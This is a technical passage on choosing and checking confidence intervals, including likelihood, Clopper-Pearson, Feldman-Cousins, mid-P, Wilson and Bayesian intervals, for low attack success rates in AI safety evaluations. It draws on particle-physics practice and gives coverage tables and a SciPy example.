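If the true rate is 10%, 12.2% of evaluations have no successes and give an interval of 0% to 9.2%, which misses the true rate. Another 1.1% have six or more successes, and their intervals also miss it. Coverage is therefore 86.7%, and in more than nine-tenths of the misses the whole interval is below the true rate.

The Wald interval covers a true rate of 10% slightly more often, 87.6% of the time. Both intervals miss the true rate when there are no successes, but with six successes the Wald interval starts at 9.9% and just includes it, while the likelihood interval starts at 13.2%.

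| True rate, 20 trials | 95% likelihood interval | 95% Wald interval | 68% likelihood interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.3% | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| 2.5% | 98.7% | 39.7% | 30.9% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 63.9% | 56.6% |
| 9.2% | 82.3% | 84.7% | 74.9% |
| 10% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 74.5% |
| 20% | 95.6% | 92.1% | 59.8% |
| 50% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 73.7% |

The 95% likelihood interval is a large improvement for true rates of 5% or less, because after no successes it runs from 0% to 9.2% instead of containing only 0%. Coverage drops for true rates just past the end of that interval, from 97% at 9.1% to 82% at 9.2%.

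The 68% interval, which physicists usually report, can fall even further short of its stated coverage. After no successes in 20 trials, its upper limit is just under 2.5%, so it excludes a true rate of 2.5%. At that rate, 60% of 20-trial evaluations produce no successes. The interval contains the true rate only when there is exactly one success, so its coverage is 31% instead of 68%.

More trials move these coverage gaps to lower rates but don't close them. The 95% interval for zero successes ends at the rate where the likelihood has fallen to 14.7% of its maximum. That maximum is 1, because a rate of 0% is certain to produce no successes, so the probability of seeing no successes at the upper end is also 14.7%. If the true rate is just above that end, almost 14.7% of evaluations will see no successes and produce an interval that misses the true rate, whether they have 20 trials or 20,000.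 For the 68% interval, the figure is 61%. If the 1,290 browser attempts against Claude Opus 5 were independent, the 95% interval for zero successes would end at 0.149%, and coverage at a true rate of 0.15% would be about 84%.

### What the published comparisons found

In their comparison of methods for success rates, Cousins and colleagues mapped the coverage of the 68% likelihood interval across true rates and numbers of trials. They found that with few trials it contains the true rate less than 68% of the time, and they noted that the literature they reviewed generally does not advocate it. They disfavour any method whose coverage falls far short when there are few trials or the rate is near 0% or 100%, because physicists often measure rates under those conditions. The same argument applies at least as strongly to AI safety evaluations.

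The verdict concerns the fixed cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.92. One of the methods Cousins and colleagues do recommend also uses the likelihood ratio, but only to rank the possible counts. Its cutoff comes from exact binomial probabilities.

According to Cousins and colleagues, a 1993 review of thirteen methods by Stein Emil Vollset found that likelihood-ratio intervals are too narrow when there are no successes or no failures. For 0 of 20, the drop rule gives an upper limit of 9.2%, but if that were the true rate, 14.7% of evaluations would still have no successes. A 95% interval that allowed 2.5% in each tail would extend to 16.8%.

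Those findings concern success rates, but physicists more often count events without a fixed number of trials, such as particle decays recorded in a month. Such counts follow the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of events. The binomial distribution approaches the Poisson when successes are rare and trials are many, so results for Poisson counts carry over to evaluations with rare successes and hundreds or thousands of attempts. In *Confidence Intervals part1*, slides from a statistics school, Kogler (2023) refers students to a 2003 note by Joel Heinrich of the CDF experiment at Fermilab on the coverage of error bars for such data.

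The coverage curve for the drop rule follows from the Poisson formula. For 68% intervals, coverage falls from 91% at 0.49 expected events to 31% at 0.51, because the interval for a count of zero ends at 0.5. For 95% intervals, the corresponding drop is at 1.92 expected events.

| Expected successes, many trials | 95% likelihood coverage | Interval entirely below the true rate | Interval entirely above it | 95% Wald coverage |
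|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 13.5% | 1.7% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 92.6% |
| 20 | 95.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.8% |

With five or more expected successes, the likelihood interval's coverage is within about two points of its nominal level, and the interval misses above and below the true rate nearly equally often. Coverage falls seriously short only at about two or three expected successes, where a count of zero is still fairly common. An evaluator who sees no successes can't tell whether the true rate lies in that region.

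### Coverage depends on counts that did not occur

The likelihood interval uses only the probability of the count the tester observed, whereas coverage is an average over all possible counts. Cousins therefore lists likelihood intervals, along with Bayesian credible intervals, among those that do not guarantee coverage.

The difference between likelihood intervals and intervals designed to guarantee coverage matters when testers decide when to stop. Cousins compares two physicists who measure how often a detector's selection system accepts an event. One checks exactly 100 events and finds that 10 passed. The other keeps going until 10 have passed, which also takes 100 events. The probability formulas for the two results differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in any likelihood ratio, so both physicists get the same likelihood interval. Methods designed to guarantee coverage give them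 different intervals.

Similarly, in a safety evaluation, one tester may plan 20 attempts and see one success, while another keeps trying until an attack works, which happens on the 20th attempt. The 95% likelihood interval is 0.3% to 20.2% for both. If the true rate is 5%, the method's coverage is 98.4% under the first plan and 93.8% under the second. Some statisticians think it is good that the interval doesn't depend on the stopping rule, on the principle that evidence should depend only on what happened. But anyone who wants a stated error rate over repeated evaluations has to know the plan as well as the count.

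### Does wide use in physics count in its favour?

Barlow and colleagues describe the drop of 1/2 as an approximation whose use is "essentially universal". Such wide use is good evidence that the rule is practical, since it works for almost any model with a likelihood that can be written down, and any physicist can read the result. Wide use is weaker evidence of good coverage for a success rate from 20 trials, because many physics fits use large samples or continuous measurements, for which the Gaussian approximation is much better.

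Simulations of other physics problems give mixed results. In *Coverage of HESSE and MINOS intervals*, hdembinski (2021) fitted the positions of two overlapping bell curves to simulated samples of 10 to 3,000 points, with 1,000 repetitions at each size. With 10 points, nominal 68% intervals contained the true value too often, 76% of the time for HESSE and 75% for MINOS. With 50 points, coverage was 75% for HESSE and 67% for MINOS, and from 200 points on, both were within about two percentage points of 68%. hdembinski concludes that MINOS did better in this fit but warns that this is not always so.

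In other problems, MINOS intervals contain the true value less often than they should. *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018) examines measurements whose error sizes are themselves uncertain. MINOS intervals with a nominal level of 68.3% contained the true value 63.1% of the time when the uncertainty on the error was 50%, and 56.4% of the time when it was 100%. *Cover Your Bases* (2022) tests intervals based on Wilks's theorem for a class of particle-physics models. These intervals usually covered too much, but in one example the coverage of 95% intervals was well below 95% for many of the true values tested. The paper considers this a significant concern because it could lead physicists to exclude theories with too much confidence.

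*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) gives a more direct defence, arguing that Wilks's theorem works "surprisingly well" for Poisson counts, even low ones. It maps the coverage of 90% intervals, for which the cutoff is a drop of 1.353 in the log-likelihood, against the strength of the signal and the expected background, meaning events from known sources that look the same as the signal. Over most of the map, coverage is at least as close to 90% as it is for intervals constructed to guarantee their coverage, which miss the exact figure because counts are whole numbers. Cousins likewise reports that MINOS performs surprisingly well in many Poisson problems.

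Coverage depends heavily on the background, because a
 background makes a count of zero rare. Suppose the expected signal is 1.36 events. With an expected background of 5 events, the 90% interval has 94% coverage by the Poisson formula. With no background, a count of zero occurs in 26% of experiments. The interval then ends just below 1.36 and misses the true signal, and coverage is only 69%. An ordinary attack success rate, if the judge makes no mistakes, corresponds to the edge of the map with no background, so the favourable results elsewhere on the map don't apply to it.

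*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* also suggests that slightly higher cutoffs would remove almost all of the undercoverage. A count of zero needs a larger increase. For a true rate just beyond the end of the 95% interval, lowering the chance of a miss from 14.7% to 5% means raising the cutoff from 1.92 to 3.00, which moves the upper end for 0 of 20 from 9.2% to 13.9%. The paper's main text cautions that Wilks's theorem can't always be relied on for precision at low counts or near a physical boundary, and suggests spot checks by simulation where its use is in doubt.

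It also recommends that physicists publish the likelihood curve so that others can apply whatever interval they prefer. For independent yes-or-no trials, AI evaluators can do that by reporting just the numbers of successes and trials, which determine the whole curve. Cousins would like papers to compare the chosen interval with those from other methods, since close agreement suggests that the sample is large enough for the choice not to matter. The choice does matter for 0 successes in 20 trials, where the upper end is 0% for the Wald interval, 9.2% for the likelihood interval and 16.8% for an exact interval with 2.5% in each tail.

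## How can simulation or exact counting guarantee coverage?

The 95% likelihood interval for 0 successes in 20 trials ends at 9.2%. An attack that works 10% of the time fails all 20 times in 12% of evaluations, so the interval misses this true rate more often than the intended 5%. The Neyman construction, Jerzy Neyman's method for building confidence intervals, prevents this. For each candidate true rate, a statistician chooses a set of plausible counts whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The confidence interval consists of the candidate rates whose sets include the observed count.

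### Five trials by hand

Five trials can produce only six success counts, so the whole construction fits in a table. Each row gives the binomial probabilities, in percent, of 0 to 5 successes at one candidate rate, followed by the counts that each of two rules accepts.

| True rate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Equal tails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 32.8 | 7.3 | 0.8 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
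| 20% | 32.8 | 41.0 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 | <0.1 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| 30% | 16.8 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0–4 | 0–3 |
| 40% | 7.8 | 25.9 | 34.6 | 23.0 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 15.6 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 7.7 | 23.0 | 34.6 | 25.9 | 7.8 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 2.8 | 13.2 | 30.9 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 1–5 | 2–5 |
| 80% | <0.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 41.0 | 32.8 | 2–5 | 2–5 |

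The equal-tails rule can reject counts at each end only if their total probability is at most 2.5%. In the 30% row, five successes has a probability of 0.2%, so the rule rejects it. Rejecting four successes as well would bring the total at that end to 3.1%, so the rule accepts four. At the other end, zero successes has a probability of 16.8%, so the rule accepts it too. The accepted counts are therefore 0 to 4, with a total probability of 99.8%.

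Once the rows are complete, the tester runs the evaluation and finds the rows that include the observed count. If one of five attempts succeeded, the equal-tails lists for 10% to 70% include that count, and the list for 80% does not. A finer grid of candidate rates gives an interval from 0.5% to 71.6%. With no successes, the same grid gives 0% to 52.2%.

Cousins explains why the interval includes the true rate at least 95% of the time. The true rate has its own row, and the counts accepted in that row occur at least 95% of the time. Whenever one of them occurs, the interval includes the true rate. The argument doesn't rely on a bell curve or a large-sample theorem, so it works as well for 5 trials as for 5,000. It assumes that the binomial model is right and that the tester chose the lists of accepted counts before seeing the result.

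### Equal tails or likelihood ratio

Clopper and Pearson published the equal-tails intervals in 1934, and their ends can be calculated without drawing up the table. The upper end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one has a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one has that probability. For 0 of 20, the upper end solves (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 16.8%. Ranucci (2009), in *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals*, carried out the full construction numerically for 10 and 100 trials and confirmed that it matches the standard formula.

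Neyman's argument works for any rule that picks the accepted counts, provided their probabilities add up to 95%. *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* (Feldman and Cousins, 1998) popularised a different rule among physicists. The rule ranks counts by a likelihood ratio, which is the count's probability at the candidate rate divided by its probability at the rate that fits it best. It then accepts counts from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches the confidence level. A standard statistics textbook already contained the equivalent hypothesis test, as Feldman and Cousins noticed just before publication.

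In the 30% row above, the ratios are 0.89 for two successes, 0.88 for one, 0.38 for three, 0.17 for zero and 0.07 for four. Adding the probabilities in that order gives running totals of 30.9%, 66.9%, 80.1% and 96.9%, which completes the list. The rule therefore accepts 0 to 3 successes, while the equal-tails rule also had to include four. The resulting intervals are shorter, at 0% to 50% for 0 of 5 and 1.0% to 65.7% for 1 of 5.

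Dividing by the best-fit probability matters when a count is improbable at every allowed value. Feldman and Cousins give the example of an experiment that expects 3 background events and 0.5 signal events. The probability of seeing no events is 3%. The best fit to that count is no signal, which raises the probability only to 5%. The ratio is therefore about 0.6, which is high enough for the rule to accept the count at the 90% level.

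For 20 trials, the 95% intervals are:

| Method | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood interval (drop of 1.92) | 0% to 9.2% | 0.3% to 20.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Likelihood-ratio ordering | 0% to 14.3% | 0.3% to 22.7% |

The 14.3% is found the same way as before, as the rate at which the list of counts no longer needs to include zero. At a candidate rate of 14%, the counts from one to seven all rank above zero, but their combined probability is only 94.7%, so the list has to include zero. At 14.5%, they reach 95.2% without it. A tester using the Clopper-Pearson method would need 24 failed attacks in a row, instead of 20, to get an upper end that low.

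Ranucci compared the two rules at the 68% level. With 10 trials, likelihood-ratio ordering gave shorter intervals for every count except three and seven, and substantially shorter ones at zero and ten. With 100 trials, it gave shorter intervals for every count. A third rule, which accepts counts in order of their probability alone, also shortened most intervals but did not improve on Clopper-Pearson at zero successes or zero failures. Coverage never fell below the claimed level for any of the three rules.

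The shorter interval from likelihood-ratio ordering has a drawback for attack success rates, where the dangerous error is an interval entirely below the true rate. Clopper-Pearson keeps that error to at most 2.5% of evaluations, whereas likelihood-ratio ordering limits only the total frequency of errors in both directions. If the true rate is 14.5%, the likelihood-ratio interval lies entirely below it whenever there are no successes, which happens in 4.4% of evaluations. With the same true rate, the Clopper-Pearson interval never does.

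### Choosing the interval after seeing the data

Feldman and Cousins wanted to prevent what they called "flip-flopping". A physicist searching for a faint signal might publish an upper limit if the result is weak and a two-sided interval if it is strong. Choosing between them based on the result makes the coverage incorrect, even though each type of interval has correct coverage when used alone.

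In their example, a physicist makes a measurement with Gaussian errors and reports limits at the 90% level. The physicist quotes an upper limit if the result is less than three standard deviations above zero, and a two-sided interval otherwise. Suppose the true value is two standard deviations above zero. The upper limit falls below it when the measurement is at least 1.28 standard deviations too low, which happens 10% of the time. The two-sided interval lies above it when the measurement is at least 1.64 standard deviations too high, which happens another 5% of the time, so coverage is 85%.

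The same thing can happen in an AI evaluation. After 0 successes in 20 attempts, a tester might report only an upper limit, the one-sided 95% limit of 13.9%, but switch to a two-sided interval after one or more successes. If the true rate is 14%, the reported interval misses it after no successes (4.9% of evaluations) and after seven or more (1.5%), so coverage is 93.6%. In general, intervals chosen this way can miss the true rate up to 5% of the time on one side and 2.5% on the other.

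Committing to one kind of interval beforehand avoids the problem. A tester who planned from the start to publish only an upper limit can use 13.9%, while one who planned a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval has to report 16.8%, even though the lower end turned out to be zero. Likelihood-ratio ordering gives a single set of intervals that automatically become upper limits when the data are weak, but the limit is slightly looser, 14.3% instead of 13.9%.

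Feldman and Cousins also objected that the traditional interval can exclude every allowed value when an experiment with background records far fewer events than expected. Intervals built with likelihood-ratio ordering always include at least one. This problem doesn't arise for a plain success rate, because some rate always fits the count.

### Toy Monte Carlo

The table for five trials relied on a formula for the probability of every outcome. Many physics experiments have far too many possible outcomes to list, so physicists simulate them. They call the simulated experiments toys or pseudo-experiments. Feldman and Cousins give a recipe that, applied to a success rate from 20 trials, runs as follows:

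1. Pick a candidate rate, say 10%.
2. Let a computer draw 20 random outcomes, each a success with probability 10%, and count the successes.
3. Find the rate that best fits this toy, and calculate D, which is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best-fit rate to 10%.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and find the cutoff, the smallest value that at least 95% of the toys do not exceed.
5. Calculate D for the real result at the same candidate rate. Keep the candidate if D is no larger than the cutoff.
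6. Repeat for a fine grid of candidate rates. The ones kept form the interval.

At a rate of 10%, about 87% of toys have one to five successes, which gives a D below 4.21. Another 12% have no successes, which gives a D of 4.21, so the cutoff is 4.21. The likelihood interval uses a cutoff of 3.84 at every rate, so it excludes 10% after no successes, even though that result is not unusual enough among the toys to justify excluding it.

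The toys use only the assumed rate and a random-number generator, so they need no further runs of the AI model and add no information about it.

Simulation is unnecessary for a single success rate. Twenty trials have 21 possible success counts, and the binomial formula gives the probability of each, so a computer can find the cutoffs exactly by adding at most 21 numbers. Simulation gives the same answer with random error. With 10,000 simulated 20-trial experiments at each candidate rate, the upper end of the interval for 0 successes in 20 trials would typically vary by about a quarter of a percentage point around 14.3%.

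Simulated datasets are useful when there are too many possible outcomes to list and the large-sample cutoff is unreliable. For example, an estimate that combines results from 100 tasks of different difficulty can depend on which tasks the model solved, and there are about 10³⁰ possible patterns of success and failure. *The Profiled Feldman–Cousins technique for confidence interval construction* (Acero, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from physics. NOvA, an experiment that studies how neutrinos change from one type to another, violates the conditions of Wilks's theorem in several ways.

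Feldman and Cousins measured the effect of the cutoff in their simplified model of a neutrino experiment with two unknown quantities. Large-sample theory gives a cutoff of 4.61 for a 90% region, but the correct cutoff varied from about 2.4 to 6.6 depending on the true values. Using 4.61 everywhere gave coverage between about 76% and 94%.

The computing time depends mostly on step 3. For a success rate, the best fit is the observed rate, and millions of toys take seconds. If each fit takes one second, 10,000 toys at each of 1,000 candidate values take about 116 days on a single processor. Higher confidence levels require more toys, because the cutoff then depends on rarer ones. *An importance sampling method for Feldman-Cousins confidence intervals* (Berns, 2023) reports that physicists may have to fit millions or billions of toys. Berns reduces the number by pooling the toys from all candidate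 values and reweighting them, so that each toy helps set the cutoff at many values.

Physicists also use simulated experiments, called toys, to check the coverage of intervals built by other methods, much as Bowyer and colleagues did for language-model evaluations. Cousins points out that a thorough check would repeat the simulations over a fine grid of values for every unknown quantity, which is usually impractical. If there are nuisance parameters, such as a judge's error rate, Acero and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee correct coverage for all their possible values.

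### Why coverage jumps

If a measurement can take any value on a continuous scale, a statistician can adjust the accepted range until it holds exactly the claimed probability. Lyons (2013), in *Bayes and Frequentism*, does this for the lifetime of a radioactive material, estimated from the time of a single decay. The decay falls between 0.17 and 1.8 lifetimes 68% of the time. An interval from 0.56 to 5.9 times the observed decay time therefore covers the true lifetime 68% of the time, whatever that lifetime is.

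Counts don't allow such fine adjustment, because a list either includes "no successes" or leaves it out, and its total probability changes by the whole probability of that count. With likelihood-ratio ordering and 20 trials, the accepted counts just below a true rate of 14.3% are 0 to 7, and coverage is 99.6%. Just above that rate, zero is no longer accepted and coverage falls to 95.0%. Coverage jumps like this wherever the true rate crosses the end of one of the 21 possible intervals and changes smoothly between jumps, so its graph against the true rate has a sawtooth shape.

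Coverage rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as the true rate changes, so a method that never falls below 95% must cover more than 95% at nearly all rates. This makes its intervals longer. Feldman and Cousins consider the excess coverage unfortunate. They argue that anyone who wants more than 90% coverage should choose a higher confidence level instead of relying on a method that overcovers.

The excess coverage is largest under the conditions typical of safety evaluations. For 20 trials and any true rate below 16.8%, a count of zero has a probability above 2.5%, so the Clopper-Pearson interval for that count always includes the true rate. The interval can then miss the true rate only when the count is too high, which the method allows with a probability of at most 2.5%. The nominal 95% interval therefore has at least 97.5% coverage in this range. Cousins and colleagues note from earlier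 work that with five trials or fewer, coverage is at least 97.5% at every true rate.

### The mid-P adjustment

Statisticians have known since 1950 that adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count removes the jumps completely. The sum is continuous, so applying the Neyman construction to it gives exactly 95% coverage and shorter intervals. But two testers with identical results would publish different intervals, and Cousins and colleagues report that hardly anyone uses the method outside theoretical discussions.

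The mid-P adjustment, which H. O. Lancaster proposed in 1961, replaces the random number with one half, so each tail includes only half the probability of the observed result. For 0 of 20, the Clopper-Pearson condition (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025 becomes ½(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025, and the upper end falls from 16.8% to 13.9%. For 1 of 20, the interval shrinks from 0.1%–24.9% to 0.3%–22.3%.

The table gives exact coverage for 20 trials, with the mid-P adjustment applied to Clopper-Pearson.

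| True rate | Clopper-Pearson | Likelihood-ratio ordering | Mid-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 14% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 93.6% |
| 14.5% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |

At many rates the three methods accept the same counts and have identical coverage. Mid-P does not guarantee coverage at every rate. At a true rate of 14%, for example, its coverage is 1.4 points too low, but its interval for zero successes is almost three points shorter than Clopper-Pearson's. The likelihood interval has a much larger shortfall, with coverage of 86.7% at a true rate of 10%.

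### What Cousins, Hymes and Tucker recommend

If coverage must never fall below the stated level, Cousins and colleagues recommend one of the two exact constructions, Clopper-Pearson to limit the error separately on each side or likelihood-ratio ordering to limit only the total error. They prefer likelihood-ratio ordering to several other rules that also guarantee coverage with short intervals, because it also works for problems with many unknowns, while the others apply only to success rates.

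*Statistics in Theory* (Cousins, 2025), a set of slides for a statistics school, calls Clopper-Pearson the standard method for success rates in particle physics and notes that the *Review of Particle Physics*, the field's main reference work, has included it since 2002. The slides also mention the complaint that it is "wastefully conservative", a phrase from the review by Brown, Cai and DasGupta.

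If approximate coverage is enough, Cousins and colleagues favour the mid-P version of either construction, but their evidence comes from a slightly different problem, the ratio of two rates when the total number of events varies at random between experiments. Coverage follows a different saw-tooth pattern for each total, and averaging over the totals partly smooths out the pattern, so mid-P coverage stays very close to the nominal level. There is no such averaging for a single success rate with a fixed number of trials, and they caution that using mid-P there would go against the conventions of particle physics.

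That caution applies to most AI evaluations, because they fix the number of trials in advance. A report with dozens of rates, each from a different number of trials, is closer to measuring the efficiency of many similar detector elements, a case where Cousins and colleagues do suggest considering mid-P. Some of the intervals then cover a little too much and others a little too little, which a reader who cares about the whole collection may accept. Errors cannot average out in this way when a single headline rate is used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

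Cousins and colleagues found no general agreement in the literature they reviewed on whether coverage should hold at every true rate or only on average. Many published comparisons average coverage over all possible true rates, which makes mid-P and similar methods look good. Cousins and colleagues object that the true rate in any one experiment is fixed, and that the average depends on an arbitrary choice of how to weight the rates.

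Ranucci shows that exact Clopper-Pearson intervals keep their guarantee when the number of trials varies at random, because the guarantee holds separately for every number of trials. If an evaluation loses three of its 20 runs to crashes unrelated to whether the attack would have worked, the tester can compute the interval from the remaining 17. If successful attacks are more likely to crash the run, the guarantee no longer applies.

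## Are simpler asymmetric intervals good enough?

Edwin Wilson's 1927 formula, a shortcut based on it, and Bayesian credible intervals are simpler options for testers who don't need the guarantee of the exact methods. Unlike the Wald interval, all three give a usable result after zero successes.

### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval keeps the Wald interval's bell curve but uses the standard error at each candidate rate p. It includes every candidate for which

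|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The ends of the interval are the rates at which the two sides are equal. Squaring both sides and writing p̂ as k/n gives a quadratic equation in p,

(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n = 0

and its two solutions are the ends:

p = [k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For 1 success in 20 trials, this is (2.92 ± 2.71)/23.84, or 0.9% to 23.6%. We can check the upper end by computing the standard error at a true rate of 23.6%. It is 9.5 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 18.6 points, which is the distance from 23.6% down to the observed 5%. For zero successes, the lower end is 0% and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 16.1% for 20 trials.

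The Python library SciPy has the formula built in. Bowyer and colleagues publish similar code for language-model evaluations:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

k, n = 1, 20
test = binomtest(k, n)
print(test.proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson"))  # 0.009 to 0.236
print(test.proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact"))   # Clopper-Pearson
print(beta(k + 1, n - k + 1).interval(0.95))      # Bayesian, uniform prior
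print(beta(k + 0.5, n - k + 0.5).interval(0.95))  # Bayesian, Jeffreys prior
```

### Adding two successes and two failures

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which is the success rate after adding 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures to the data. For 1 of 20, the midpoint is 12.3% instead of 5%. The statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull simplified this in 1998 by adding two successes and two failures, then using the Wald formula. One success in 20 becomes 3 in 24, which gives 12.5% ± 13.2 points, or −0.7% to 25.7%. Zero in 20 becomes 2 in 24, which gives −2.7% to 19.4%.

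The negative lower ends show that these intervals still use the Wald formula. Cutting the lower ends off at zero does no harm here because the upper ends are high enough.

Brown and colleagues recommend the shortcut for more than 40 trials, because it is easier to remember than Wilson's formula and gives nearly the same interval. For 40 or fewer, they prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because the shortcut gives longer intervals. Anglin prefers the shortcut for its simplicity. Agresti and Coull, in a comment printed with the paper by Brown and colleagues, keep it for elementary teaching and use the Wilson interval in practice. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta, also commenting on that paper, think simplicity should count only in the classroom, since researchers no longer calculate by hand. SciPy computes the Wilson interval, so an AI evaluator who has it has little reason to use the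 shortcut.

### Bayesian credible intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to an area of 1 gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is after the test. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

The usual priors for a success rate belong to the beta family, which has the form pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The binomial likelihood has the same form, so multiplying the two adds the exponents. After k successes in n trials, the posterior is therefore a beta distribution with parameters k + a and n − k + b. The prior has the same effect as adding a successes and b failures to the data.

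The uniform prior has a = b = 1 and gives equal weight to all success rates. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½ and gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. For example, it gives rates below 1% a probability of 6.4%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior.

Both priors involve assumptions. A prior that is uniform for the success rate is not uniform for its log-odds, so someone who claims to know nothing about the rate still has to choose a scale. Jeffreys designed his prior to give equivalent answers on every scale. Cousins and colleagues point to the many known problems with using any prior to represent "no prior information".

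The choice of prior matters most when the data contain no successes, because all the successes in the posterior then come from the prior. After 0 successes in 20 trials, the posterior mean is 4.5% with the uniform prior (1 success in 22 trials) and 2.4% with the Jeffreys prior (half a success in 21).

The result also depends on which 5% of the posterior the interval leaves out. The standard choice is to leave out 2.5% at each end (equal tails). With the uniform prior, the interval for 0 of 20 then runs from 0.12% to 16.1%. Its upper end solves (1 − p)²¹ = 0.025, so it equals the Clopper-Pearson upper end for 0 of 21. But its lower end excludes a rate of 0%, even though that rate fits the data best.

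Brown and colleagues therefore move the lower end to zero when there are no successes and leave the upper end unchanged, at 11.7% with the Jeffreys prior. A tester could instead put the whole 5% in the upper tail, which lowers the upper end to 13.3% with the uniform prior and 9.0% with the Jeffreys prior. The upper end of a "95% credible interval" for 0 of 20 can therefore range from 9.0% to 16.1%, so a report that uses one should state the prior and the treatment of the tails.

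Jeffreys intervals can also be justified without relying on the prior. Brown and colleagues show that these intervals closely approximate the mid-P version of Clopper-Pearson, though the approximation is rougher at zero successes.

### All the intervals for 20 trials

The first table gives each method's 95% interval. For 0 of 20, the two Bayesian methods set the lower end to zero and leave 2.5% of the posterior probability above the upper end. The last column gives the probability of seeing no successes in 20 trials if the true rate is just above the upper end of the interval for 0 of 20. If that probability is high, the method will often give an interval that lies entirely below such a true rate.

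| Method | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Chance of no successes just above the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | nearly 100% |
| Likelihood (drop of 1.92) | 0% to 9.2% | 0.3% to 20.2% | 14.7% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 11.7% | 0.5% to 21.1% | 8.4% |
| Mid-P | 0% to 13.9% | 0.3% to 22.3% | 5.0% |
| Likelihood-ratio ordering | 0% to 14.3% | 0.3% to 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 3.0% |
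| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 3.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 2.5% |
| Agresti-Coull | −2.7% to 19.4% | −0.7% to 25.7% | 1.3% |

The second table gives each method's exact coverage at five true rates.

| Method | True rate 0.8% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 14.8% | 63.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Likelihood (drop of 1.92) | 98.9% | 98.4% | 86.7% | 89.6% | 95.6% |
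| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 98.9% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 89.6% | 95.6% |
| Mid-P | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| Likelihood-ratio ordering | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 95.6% |
| Wilson | 85.2% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 85.2% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Agresti-Coull | 98.9% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 97.4% | 95.6% |

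The Wilson interval and the uniform-prior interval are almost the same for 20 trials, and they have identical coverage at all five rates. Both are least reliable when the true rate is very low. The Wilson interval for one success starts at 0.89%, so if the true rate is slightly lower than that, only a count of zero gives an interval that contains it, and coverage is about 84%. Coverage also dips to 89% just below a true rate of 2.8% and to 92% just below 5.2%, where the intervals for two and three successes start.

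As the number of trials grows, the deepest dip in the Wilson interval's coverage moves towards a success rate of zero but doesn't get shallower. Brown and colleagues calculate that in large samples the lowest coverage is 83.8%, at about 0.18 expected successes. If at least one success is expected, the Wilson interval's lowest coverage in large samples is 92%, compared with 86% for the Wald interval.

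Brown and colleagues also repair Wilson's interval by replacing its lower end with one based on the Poisson distribution when there are only one or two successes (or three, in samples of more than 50). For 1 success in 20 trials, the lower end drops from 0.9% to 0.3%. With this change, coverage tends to be above the nominal level when the true success rate is near zero.

The Jeffreys interval's coverage dips at higher rates. When the true rate is 12%, 7.8% of evaluations have no successes, and the interval then excludes the true rate. Brown and colleagues fix this by using the Clopper-Pearson upper end, 16.8%, when there are no successes.

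### Must coverage hold at every true rate?

Whether a dip to 84% or 90% disqualifies a method depends on whether 95% is meant as a minimum or a target. Brown and colleagues want coverage close to 95% at most true rates, and they consider a method inaccurate if it overshoots too. Since coverage has to oscillate, they prefer that it oscillate around 95% rather than stay above it. They therefore compare methods by average coverage over all true rates, average distance from 95%, and interval length. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals do well on all three, even for small samples.

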